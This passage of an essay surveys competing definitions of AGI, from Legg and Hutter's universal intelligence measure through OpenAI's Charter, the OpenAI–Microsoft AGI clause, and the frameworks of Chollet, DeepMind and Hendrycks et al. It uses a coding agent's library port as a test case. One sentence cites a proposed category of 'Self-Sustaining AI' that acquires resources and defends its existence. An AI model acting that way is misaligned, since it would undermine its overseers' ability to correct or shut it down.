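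However, the result depends heavily on the weights. If the specialist's perfect score came in the simple environment instead of the complex one, its total would be about 0.54 and it would beat the generalist. *K* also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. Even so, ten extra bits make an environment's weight about a thousand times smaller. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

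The measure has no threshold at which AGI begins. It ranks agents from one that acts at random up to AIXI, which gets the highest possible score. A human score might serve as the threshold, but nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter suspected that it might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing what people see, hear and feel. Superintelligence is further up the same scale, but the formula can't locate Bostrom's kind without a human score, since he defined it by comparison with the best human brains.

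Nobody can calculate a real system's score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the formula into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They argued that progress toward generally intelligent machines would be hard to measure reliably without a more precise definition. By 2023, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, Legg favored comparing machines with humans.

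The JustHTML port fits the formula well as an environment. The agent's actions are its edits and commands, its observations are the results, and its reward could be the share of tests that the library passes. Codex would earn 8,892 out of 8,905, or more than 0.998. But a program describing this environment would have to include the rules of HTML5 and thousands of tests. Even if that program were only 1,000 bits long, which is far too short, the environment's weight would be about 1 divided by 10<sup>301</sup>. The port would therefore add almost nothing to the agent's score, and would matter only as a hint that the same agent also does well in many other, simpler environments.

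### What the definitions share

The early definitions overlap a good deal on breadth and learning. They differ more on autonomy, and most on how well a system has to perform.

| Definition | Breadth | Learning | Autonomy | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Nearly all industrial and military work that needs human intelligence | Acquires general knowledge | Takes over from people but follows orders | Rivals or surpasses the human brain |
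| Nilsson, 2005, adopted by Goertzel in 2014 | Any of thousands of human jobs | People can teach it new jobs | Not stated | Acceptable work |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | Varied problems in varied contexts | Learns problems unknown when people built it | "Autonomous self-control" | Not stated |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Every environment that a computer could simulate | Discovers what earns the reward | Chooses every action itself | A continuous scale |

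Every row includes breadth and learning, although Gubrud says less about learning than the others do. Only Goertzel and Pennachin name autonomy as a requirement. Gubrud takes it for granted, as do Legg and Hutter, and Nilsson could argue that an employee who needed instructions for each step would not be doing the job. None of them treats autonomy as enough on its own.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares "general intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are complex terms of approval, such as "democracy" or "art", that rival groups apply differently while knowing that others dispute their use. The early history of AGI partly fits this description. Its promoters said in print that they had no exact definition, and they let contributors to the same book disagree about what intelligence was. Anyone who says that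 companies have lowered the original threshold therefore has to explain which threshold they mean.

The complaint still has some force, because every early definition required breadth, even though they didn't share a threshold. A company that called a system AGI only because it could finish long programming jobs would be dropping that requirement. These texts also give some support to the opposite complaint. Gubrud and Goertzel allowed for superhuman systems from the start, but neither required a machine to beat the best humans at everything, and Nilsson would have settled for one that could learn to do ordinary jobs acceptably.

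## AGI in company charters, contracts and public claims, 2018 to 2026

In April 2018 the research company OpenAI made AGI its official purpose and published a definition of it. By July 2019 the term was also in a contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would have lost valuable rights if AGI were declared. Goertzel and Pennachin could leave their definition loose because no money depended on it, but OpenAI and Microsoft needed to know when a system counted as AGI.

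### The Charter's definition

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI states that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the new Charter on April 10, 2018, in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines*.

OpenAI used this definition in a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Keeping the promise requires judging how near AGI is, and the Charter contains no test for that.

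A coding agent comes closest to meeting the "highly autonomous" part of the Charter's definition. Codex worked on the JavaScript port for hours with almost no direction. The Charter doesn't specify how much autonomy counts as high, but it doesn't require a system to choose its own goals.

"Outperform humans" is harder to satisfy, partly because the Charter doesn't specify which humans. For paid work, the natural comparison is with people who do the job for a living, since a hospital would compare a system that performs surgery with surgeons rather than with the average person. Suppose an economy has ten equally valuable occupations, including surgery, plumbing, accounting and programming. A typical person has trained for one of them, so a system that matched that person would be competent at one and a beginner at the other nine. A system that met the Charter's definition would have to beat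 surgeons at surgery, accountants at accounting and so on, in at least six of the ten occupations, which no human could do.

The Charter's AGI is therefore more broadly capable than any individual person. It need not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, because a system could qualify as AGI by being slightly better than ordinary professionals at a little over half of all work. OpenAI published this demanding definition in 2018, before coding agents appeared, so skeptics did not invent the high standard in response to them.

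Coding agents fail the "most economically valuable work" test in OpenAI's Charter because programming is only one occupation. The Charter also doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether physical work counts.

Small changes in wording greatly change what counts as AGI. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable "cognitive tasks as well or better than a human", which excludes manual work and requires a system only to match humans. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy or work. In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale for tracking progress toward AGI, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Agents that can take actions were at level 3. Fortune (2024) noted that the scale did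 not include the term AGI.

### The Microsoft contract

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft because it needed money for computing power. Microsoft invested $1 billion and received a commercial license and the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. The license excluded AGI, which fitted OpenAI's promise in its Charter not to let AGI "unduly concentrate power".

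The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the companies had copied the Charter's definition into the contract almost word for word, including its ambiguities.

OpenAI alone could decide when a system met this definition. According to court filings reviewed by GeekWire, a declaration by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking* summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable". They accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI.

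In a 2023 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The news site The Information reported this after seeing documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and Willison (2026) quotes the report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

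Landymore, also citing The Information, puts the sum at roughly $92 billion and calls the milestone "sufficient AGI". Reaching it would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and let OpenAI sell its models through other cloud companies. The lower figure matches the one in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), which describes Microsoft planning documents from early 2023. These accounts don't make clear whether the profit test replaced the Charter's definition or applied alongside it.

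The sum came from a limit on investors' returns. OpenAI had set up a "capped-profit" company in 2019, with a cap so high that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted it was "terribly constraining". The profit test makes sense as a way of deciding when OpenAI had done enough for its investors, but it is a poor test of general intelligence. A program that could only pick winning stocks might pass it, while a system as capable as a human at everything might fail if competitors sold equally good systems cheaply. The test was also less objective than a dollar figure suggests, because the systems only had to be capable of earning the profits, so someone would have had to forecast them.

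### The claims of 2023

While the lawyers were settling on a profit figure, some researchers argued that AGI had begun to appear. In March 2023 Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about OpenAI's new model GPT-4. They wrote that the model's capabilities were broad and deep enough that it could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. A news report quoted by the technology writer Siegler describes their evidence as early hints of general intelligence, including signs of human-level reasoning.

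A year later Musk used this sentence from the "Sparks" paper in court, where it was useful to him because Microsoft's own researchers had written it. His complaint, which Reason quotes, alleged that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside the exclusive license Microsoft had held since September 2020. But the researchers had also called GPT-4 an incomplete version of AGI, which may mean that it was not yet AGI.

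In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist and former director of research at Google, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the language models of the time already had the most important parts of AGI. They held this view even though the models invented citations and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, though it was slow and unreliable by later standards.

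Their argument rests on five kinds of breadth. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, perform many different tasks, work with images and sometimes sound as well as text, and use dozens of languages. They could also follow instructions for new tasks, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered especially important. Unlike Deep Blue, a language model could take on a task its designers had never imagined if a user described it.

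Autonomy is not one of the five, although the list of tasks includes calling on other services to take actions. The essay also discusses a test that requires autonomy. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million online. The AI might have to study the market, design a product, find a manufacturer, agree on a contract and keep adjusting its advertising. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that models could already do each step in principle, and that models able to carry out the whole plan reliably were "likely imminent".

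So they believed AGI had arrived before any system could reliably meet the delegated-goal criterion. They also doubted that being capable is the same as making money, an objection that applies equally to the $100 billion test.

Their argument is weakest on performance level. They claimed that the models were competent at almost any information task that can be put into words and scored. Yet they admitted that models which had passed law and medical exams were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors, because developers often tune a model to the kinds of questions on the test. They also wrote that general intelligence needs "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition", which is hard to reconcile with announcing that it is already here. They replied to people who pointed out the models' flaws that fixing every flaw, including those humans share, would mean building a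 superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas was still making a similar complaint in 2026.

A week after the essay appeared, Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, placed it in a long line of overexcited predictions. He gave the example of Minsky, who apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig quote Marcus's more basic objection that the models learn to "sound and seem human" but have no idea what they are saying. He thought robust AI would also need machinery for manipulating symbols, like that of the General Problem Solver.

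Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that how a system works should not disqualify it. They argued that the criticism fails if the system passes a well-constructed test, and that if an unintelligent system passes, people should change the test. This is a fair reply to anyone who insists on principle that a system must use symbols, but it depends on having a good test, and they acknowledged that better tests were still needed.

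Other critics objected to the standard itself. In the podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), the hosts called the essay's claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". The "Levels of AGI" paper by Morris and colleagues, *Position* (November 2023), cited "Sparks" and the essay as examples of how far experts disagreed. It described AGI as AI "at least as capable as a human at most tasks". This definition is easier to satisfy than the Charter's because a system only has to equal a human.

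### How the clause ended

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure as a more conventional for-profit company and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft refused to approve the change without guaranteed access to OpenAI's technology after AGI. Landymore reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

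An autonomous coding agent would not have met the Charter's definition by itself, since programming does not make up most economically valuable work. A supporter might reply that a very good coding agent could automate much other work. The Information reported that OpenAI regarded AI for senior software engineers as "a key step" toward the Charter's kind of AGI. Declaring AGI because of such an agent would have treated a step toward AGI as AGI itself.

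On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would decide. Microsoft could now develop AGI by itself, which it had not been free to do before. If it used OpenAI's technology for this before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which can be measured without agreeing on what AGI is.

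In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They replaced the agreement two months later, and the statements that OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published on April 27 don't mention AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | Not mentioned |
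| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI, with payment spread over a longer period | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

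The revenue share stayed at the same percentage, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives as 20 percent. The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison read those words as the end of the AGI clause, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) reached the same conclusion. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft said so directly, and their statements do not explain what happened to the research rights. But no term they announced in April depends on AGI.

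OpenAI also gave the term less prominence elsewhere. It published new principles that month, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found them less focused on a future AGI than the 2018 Charter.

### How far money explains the definitions

Different parties had financial reasons to set the threshold for AGI at different points, and the contracts document some of these incentives. Before October 2025, OpenAI could gain leverage by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would then lose access to future models. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* described a contractual dispute as almost inevitable because the agreement was so opaque and the sums were so large. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called any milestone that AI companies awarded themselves "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Musk, who was seeking up to $134 billion in damages,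 had a financial reason to argue that GPT-4 already qualified.

An incentive does not establish a motive, however, and Nadella may have believed what he said. The "Sparks" researchers worked for Microsoft, whose license did not cover AGI, so their claim went against their employer's interest under the contract, but it also made a product Microsoft was selling sound impressive. Anyone who attributes the paper to financial motives has to choose between these interests, and neither shows what the researchers were thinking.

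OpenAI's interests conflicted too. The AI Now Institute argues that claims about AGI are central to AI companies' pitch to investors, which is plausible, though the institute infers a motive from who benefits. Formally declaring AGI could also have been awkward for OpenAI, since the Charter commits it to using its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and critics would have asked how it was doing so. In September 2023, Altman announced, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. Marcus notes that Altman retracted the claim within hours. The Decoder reports that in August 2025, while the contract still depended on AGI, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

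Financial motives explain the $100 billion test much better than they explain the wider disagreement, because the figure came directly from what investors were owed. Gubrud, Nilsson and Goertzel had set different standards years before OpenAI existed, and Willison found that the Charter's wording had not changed since at least March 2019. When OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" in September 2026, the company still had to sell products and impress investors, but its payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether he was right.

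## Definitions that can be scored, 2019 to 2025

For nearly seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract that depended on AGI, and its most precise test for AGI was a sum of money. Meanwhile, researchers tried to define general intelligence in ways that outsiders could measure. François Chollet proposed a measure in 2019, Google DeepMind published its "Levels of AGI" in 2023, and a group of more than thirty researchers scored progress toward AGI as a percentage in October 2025. A system gets no credit under any of these definitions simply for working without direction.

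### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, then at Google, argued that AI researchers were measuring the wrong thing when they built programs to beat people at board games and video games and treated each win as a step toward general intelligence. A person who plays chess very well must have learned the game with an ability they could have used to learn other things, but a machine may have acquired its skill in some other way.

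Chollet says developers can "buy" skill for a machine by building in knowledge or by supplying huge amounts of training data. His extreme case is a program that stores a vast table of situations and the right action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar entry. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but it would fail in a situation unlike those in its table. His real example is OpenAI Five, which had 45,000 years' worth of practice at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

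Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks. His formula takes account of three things:

- **Priors** are what the system knows before it starts.
- **Experience** is the practice or data it gets.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the situations in the test differ from the ones it practiced on.

Suppose two people learn a card game. One plays well after five rounds and the other after five hundred. They would then score the same on a test of skill, but by this definition the first is more intelligent, provided neither had played anything similar before.

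Programming skill alone therefore can't show that a system is intelligent. GPT-5.2 had already trained on an enormous amount of text and code before it ported JustHTML. It also had a test suite that encoded the rules and a finished solution in another language. These advantages make the port less impressive by Chollet's measure, but they don't show that the model is unintelligent. The same 9,000 lines could have come from a system that learns very efficiently or from one that had seen many parsers.

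It is also somewhat unclear what to measure. Chollet separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is the procedure that trains a neural network, and the skill program is the trained network. GPT-5.2, whose weights did not change during the port, looks like a skill program in this sense. But Chollet also calls a program an intelligent system if it can study a puzzle and write a second program to solve it. Codex did something like that when it used the test results to write a parser.

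The distinction also applies to autonomy. In Chollet's model, a skill program can handle a long series of situations without going back to the system that made it, so it can be highly autonomous without being intelligent. He values a different kind of autonomy, the ability to handle situations that a system's creators did not foresee, without further human help. He calls this broad generalization, and one of his examples is a robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. A coding agent might work alone for a week without encountering anything that unfamiliar.

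Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of colored-grid puzzles, to test for general intelligence. The test-taker sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge, only what psychologists think people know from birth or soon after, such as that objects don't vanish and that small numbers can be added. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, became part of the argument about AGI in 2026.

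The complaint that skeptics keep moving the goalposts was already old in 2019. The historian Pamela McCorduck had described a chorus of critics who answered each success, such as a program that played good checkers, with "that's not thinking". Chollet thinks the critics had a point, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who worked out how to build the program. By this reasoning, someone can admire the JavaScript port and still ask for different evidence without moving the goalposts.

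He sets no single threshold for general intelligence because he regards it as a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks. He compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can swim, climb and play basketball, but no human body is suited to the surface of Venus. Human intelligence is likewise general only across the kinds of tasks humans do, so he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all agents on a universal scale.

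One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only true one. He also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want the task done. For example, someone who needs an HTML parser has no reason to care how much code the model was trained on.

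### The DeepMind levels

Chollet's measure makes it hard to credit a system for what it can already do. Google DeepMind's framework credits existing abilities regardless of how the system acquired them. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. Legg, who had suggested the name AGI two decades earlier, was a co-author.

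| Performance level | Standard | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | **Emerging AGI:** ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
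| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa; the best language models at short essays and simple coding | **Competent AGI:** not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | **Expert AGI:** not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | **Exceptional AGI:** not yet achieved |
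| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** not yet achieved |

These ratings date from 2023. The September 2025 version uses "Exceptional" instead of the original "Virtuoso" for level 4, but it keeps the old assessment of which levels AI had reached.

From level 2 upward, a system is compared with people who have the skill in question. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating at a given level, the system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks. Suppose a system is Expert at three tasks out of ten, Competent at two and Emerging at five. It is Competent or better at only half of them, so it is rated an Emerging AGI.

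If the same system improved until it was Competent at seven tasks out of ten, its rating would be unclear. "Most" suggests that seven would be enough, but Morris and colleagues also write that the required share will probably be very high, though less than 100 percent, and they decline to set a number. They don't list the tasks either, but describe what a good test would contain and leave others to build it. The grid therefore gives people a shared vocabulary but no way to score a system. It is easier to show that a system has *not* reached a level, since a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately.

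The vocabulary is still useful because many of the rival definitions fit somewhere on the grid. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had arrived at Emerging. They think Competent AGI best matches many older conceptions of AGI, and they match the definition in OpenAI's Charter with Exceptional. That last match is debatable, because the Charter's wording could also describe a system slightly better than ordinary professionals, which would be closer to Competent. Two people who agree about everything a model can do can still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one has level 1 in mind and the other level 4.

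ASI is the highest level in the general column, so in this scheme it is a kind of AGI rather than something that comes after it. It has to outperform every human across a wide range of tasks, but a small margin is enough, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence had to be much better than the best humans. Morris and colleagues add that an ASI might also do things no human can, such as communicate with animals. Someone who won't call a system AGI until it beats every expert at everything is requiring level 5, three levels above the one that fits many older definitions.

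The grid has only two columns, and Lassiter and Bent note that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized it for treating generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality in five steps instead. The objection matters for coding agents because an agent that writes software, analyzes data and fills in spreadsheets does much more than one clearly scoped task, but may be far from handling most of the mental work people do.

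Legg later described a simpler scale in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*. On this scale, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony, and ASI goes beyond full AGI. Legg would test a candidate on typical human tasks, then give teams of people months to look for a weak point.

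### Why DeepMind keeps autonomy separate

The 2023 framework has a second scale for autonomy, which describes how a person and an AI system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example from 2023 | What would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The human does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Nothing needed |
| 1: Tool | The human controls the task and the AI automates minor parts | A grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI |
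| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it | A model that generates code to speed up programming | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the human gives guidance or does parts of the task | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
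| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts by itself, not yet possible | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

Morris and colleagues keep this scale out of the definition of AGI because ability makes a way of working possible but doesn't determine whether people choose it. In their example, people will still need to drive manually in lessons and tests even when cars can drive themselves anywhere. Similarly, a company might build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone, and it would be odd if that decision meant the system was no longer AGI.

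A related reason they give is that a definition should depend on what a system could do, not on how people have deployed it. Laws, social attitudes or safety worries may keep a capable system out of use. Separating the scales also helps with judging risk, since the same model may be fairly safe as a consultant but dangerous as an unsupervised agent.

These are good reasons not to require that a system actually work alone. They are weaker reasons to reject the delegated-goal criterion, which concerns whether it can work alone. Codex could have worked out the steps of the port even if Willison had left approvals on. The argument about self-driving cars doesn't rule out that capability as part of general intelligence.

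Morris and colleagues consider certain "metacognitive" abilities essential to generality, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask a human for help. They also praise Suleyman's money-making test for its focus on complex tasks with many steps. So under their framework, a system that could never finish a long job by itself would probably fall short of the higher general levels because of the tasks it couldn't do. Finishing long jobs of only one kind would not be enough to reach those levels.

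On the performance scale, the JustHTML port belongs in the narrow column and should be compared with the work of programmers who know both languages. Few of them could write 9,000 lines of JavaScript in an evening and pass nearly every test, so a rating of Expert or higher for this kind of task seems plausible. But nobody gave the same job to a sample of programmers, so the port's percentile is unknown. A rating in the general column is even harder to assign. GPT-5.2 was at least an Emerging AGI, because the ChatGPT of 2023 already was one, but a successful port doesn't show how well it does at most other tasks.

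Willison reviewed a plan, asked for an extra milestone and then mostly left the agent alone, so the job as a whole fits level 4 of the autonomy scale well. The hours after "do the rest" look more like level 5, but Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 agent knows when to consult people. This agent never had to show that it did, and it paused only because it had run out of allowance.

The 2023 table had code-generating models at level 2, so programming had moved up about two levels in two years. According to the same table, level 4 would probably require an Expert AGI. Codex need not have been one, because Morris and colleagues had also predicted that general systems would be uneven, and that this could allow more autonomy in tasks that suited a system's strengths. They would expect a system that is very good at programming and much less good at other things to code alone for hours.

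### A well-educated adult in ten parts

DeepMind had left the choice of tasks open. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) chose them and added a numerical score. Dan Hendrycks is at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. His coauthors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Marcus, who disputed OpenAI's "AGI era" a year later.

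Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistics on intelligence tests. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and each of those into narrower ones. They chose ten broad abilities, made each worth a tenth of the total score, and defined AGI as a score of 100 percent.

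| Ability (10 points each) | What a test might ask | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete? | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from examples | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keep track of a list while it changes | 2 | 4 |
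| Long-term memory storage | Recall the grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 came out in 2025, and in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still showed scores for only these two models. The totals therefore don't show how close the systems of late 2026 are to AGI. They do show how uneven the two models' abilities were. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

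Developers can hide a gap of this kind with workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". If a model can't form lasting memories, developers can give it a very long input containing everything it needs, or let it search outside files. The researchers think this gives a misleading impression of generality and will fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Codex used a mild version of this when it wrote its plan to a file and saved its progress as it went, which was enough for a job of four and a half hours.

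Neither autonomy nor programming is among the ten abilities. The closest is planning, which is worth 1 point out of 100. The sample task is to plan a two-week trip to three European cities, with a friend to meet in one of them and direct flights between only some pairs. GPT-5 already had that point. An agent could therefore go from porting one library to porting any library without any direct effect on its score.

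The omission is deliberate, at least for programming. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure basic mental abilities rather than job skills, so they use other names for systems that people often confuse with AGI. "Self-Sustaining AI" can operate autonomously for an indefinite time, acquire resources and defend its existence. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. "Superintelligence" greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some of these systems could arrive before AGI. They are less explicit about autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that their definition doesn't state whether doing well when prompted is enough. If it is, a system could score 100 percent while a person directed it from one question to the next.

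### Weights and averages

*A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper offers a test instead of a definition in ordinary words. The paper does contain such a definition, but the test doesn't quite match it. A score of 100 percent represents someone "highly proficient" in every area tested, and the sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a comparison of musical notes. Plenty of well-educated adults would miss some of these. If they are still generally intelligent, the pass mark is too high, and an AI that scores 95 percent might count as AGI.

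The equal weights are harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 percent for speed and zero for long-term memory storage, which gives it 9 points from those two abilities. A system that scores 90 percent for knowledge and zero for speed also gets 9 points. The second system's slowness is a nuisance, but the first system's inability to retain anything new seems to leave it without part of general intelligence.

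How the scores are combined matters as much as the weights. Take a system that scores 1.0 on eight abilities and 0.1 on the other two. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, adds the scores and divides by ten:

(8 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.82

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root:

(1.0<sup>8</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup>)<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.63

The arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses much more than the geometric mean does. If one of the two weak abilities improved from 0.1 to 0.2, the arithmetic mean would rise by only 0.01, to 0.83, while the geometric mean would rise by more than 0.04, to about 0.68. Anyone who thinks a general mind is only as good as its weakest parts should prefer the geometric mean. But a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, so both would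 score 0 overall, and the large improvement between them would not show.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They call their weights one of many possible choices, and they warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They sensibly recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total, but ten scores don't give a yes-or-no answer to whether a system is AGI, which was the attraction of having a single score.

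### Human tests for machines

Even perfect weights would not help if the tests measure different things in machines than in people. Chollet had raised this problem six years earlier. In the 1960s the program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, but its programmer had studied the puzzles and written the method into it. Psychologists assume that people haven't prepared for a test, which is hard to ensure with a machine.

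Chollet also advised against testing abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, because such tests measure what a system has learned rather than how well it learns. General knowledge and mathematics arguably belong in the same category. GPT-5 got 29 of its 57 points, just over half, from these three areas, where training data can raise scores a great deal.

Hendrycks and colleagues tell evaluators to rephrase questions and use similar ones, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. They also describe tasks rather than relying on fixed sets of questions, so testers can use the best material available, but different graders may then reach different totals. Fresh questions guard only against memorized answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a standard procedure makes a test repeatable without showing that it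 measures the same thing in an AI system as in a person. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose work Hendrycks and colleagues cite, found that language models' abilities are correlated, as people's are, but it is still unclear whether this reflects general intelligence or only what the models have learned.

DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Morris and Legg. They criticized both Chollet's and Hendrycks's efforts for leaving out parts of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. Their own list has ten faculties, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. A representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education would take the same tests as the AI systems under the same conditions, and each system's profile would show the share of those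 people it beat on each faculty. The profile has no total score, so strength in one area can't hide weakness in another.

Autonomy is missing here too, though planning counts toward a faculty called executive functions. Burnell and colleagues expect long tasks to be hard for a system that can't plan, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to practical work. They illustrated the method with hypothetical systems because several faculties, including learning, don't yet have good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to build such tests.

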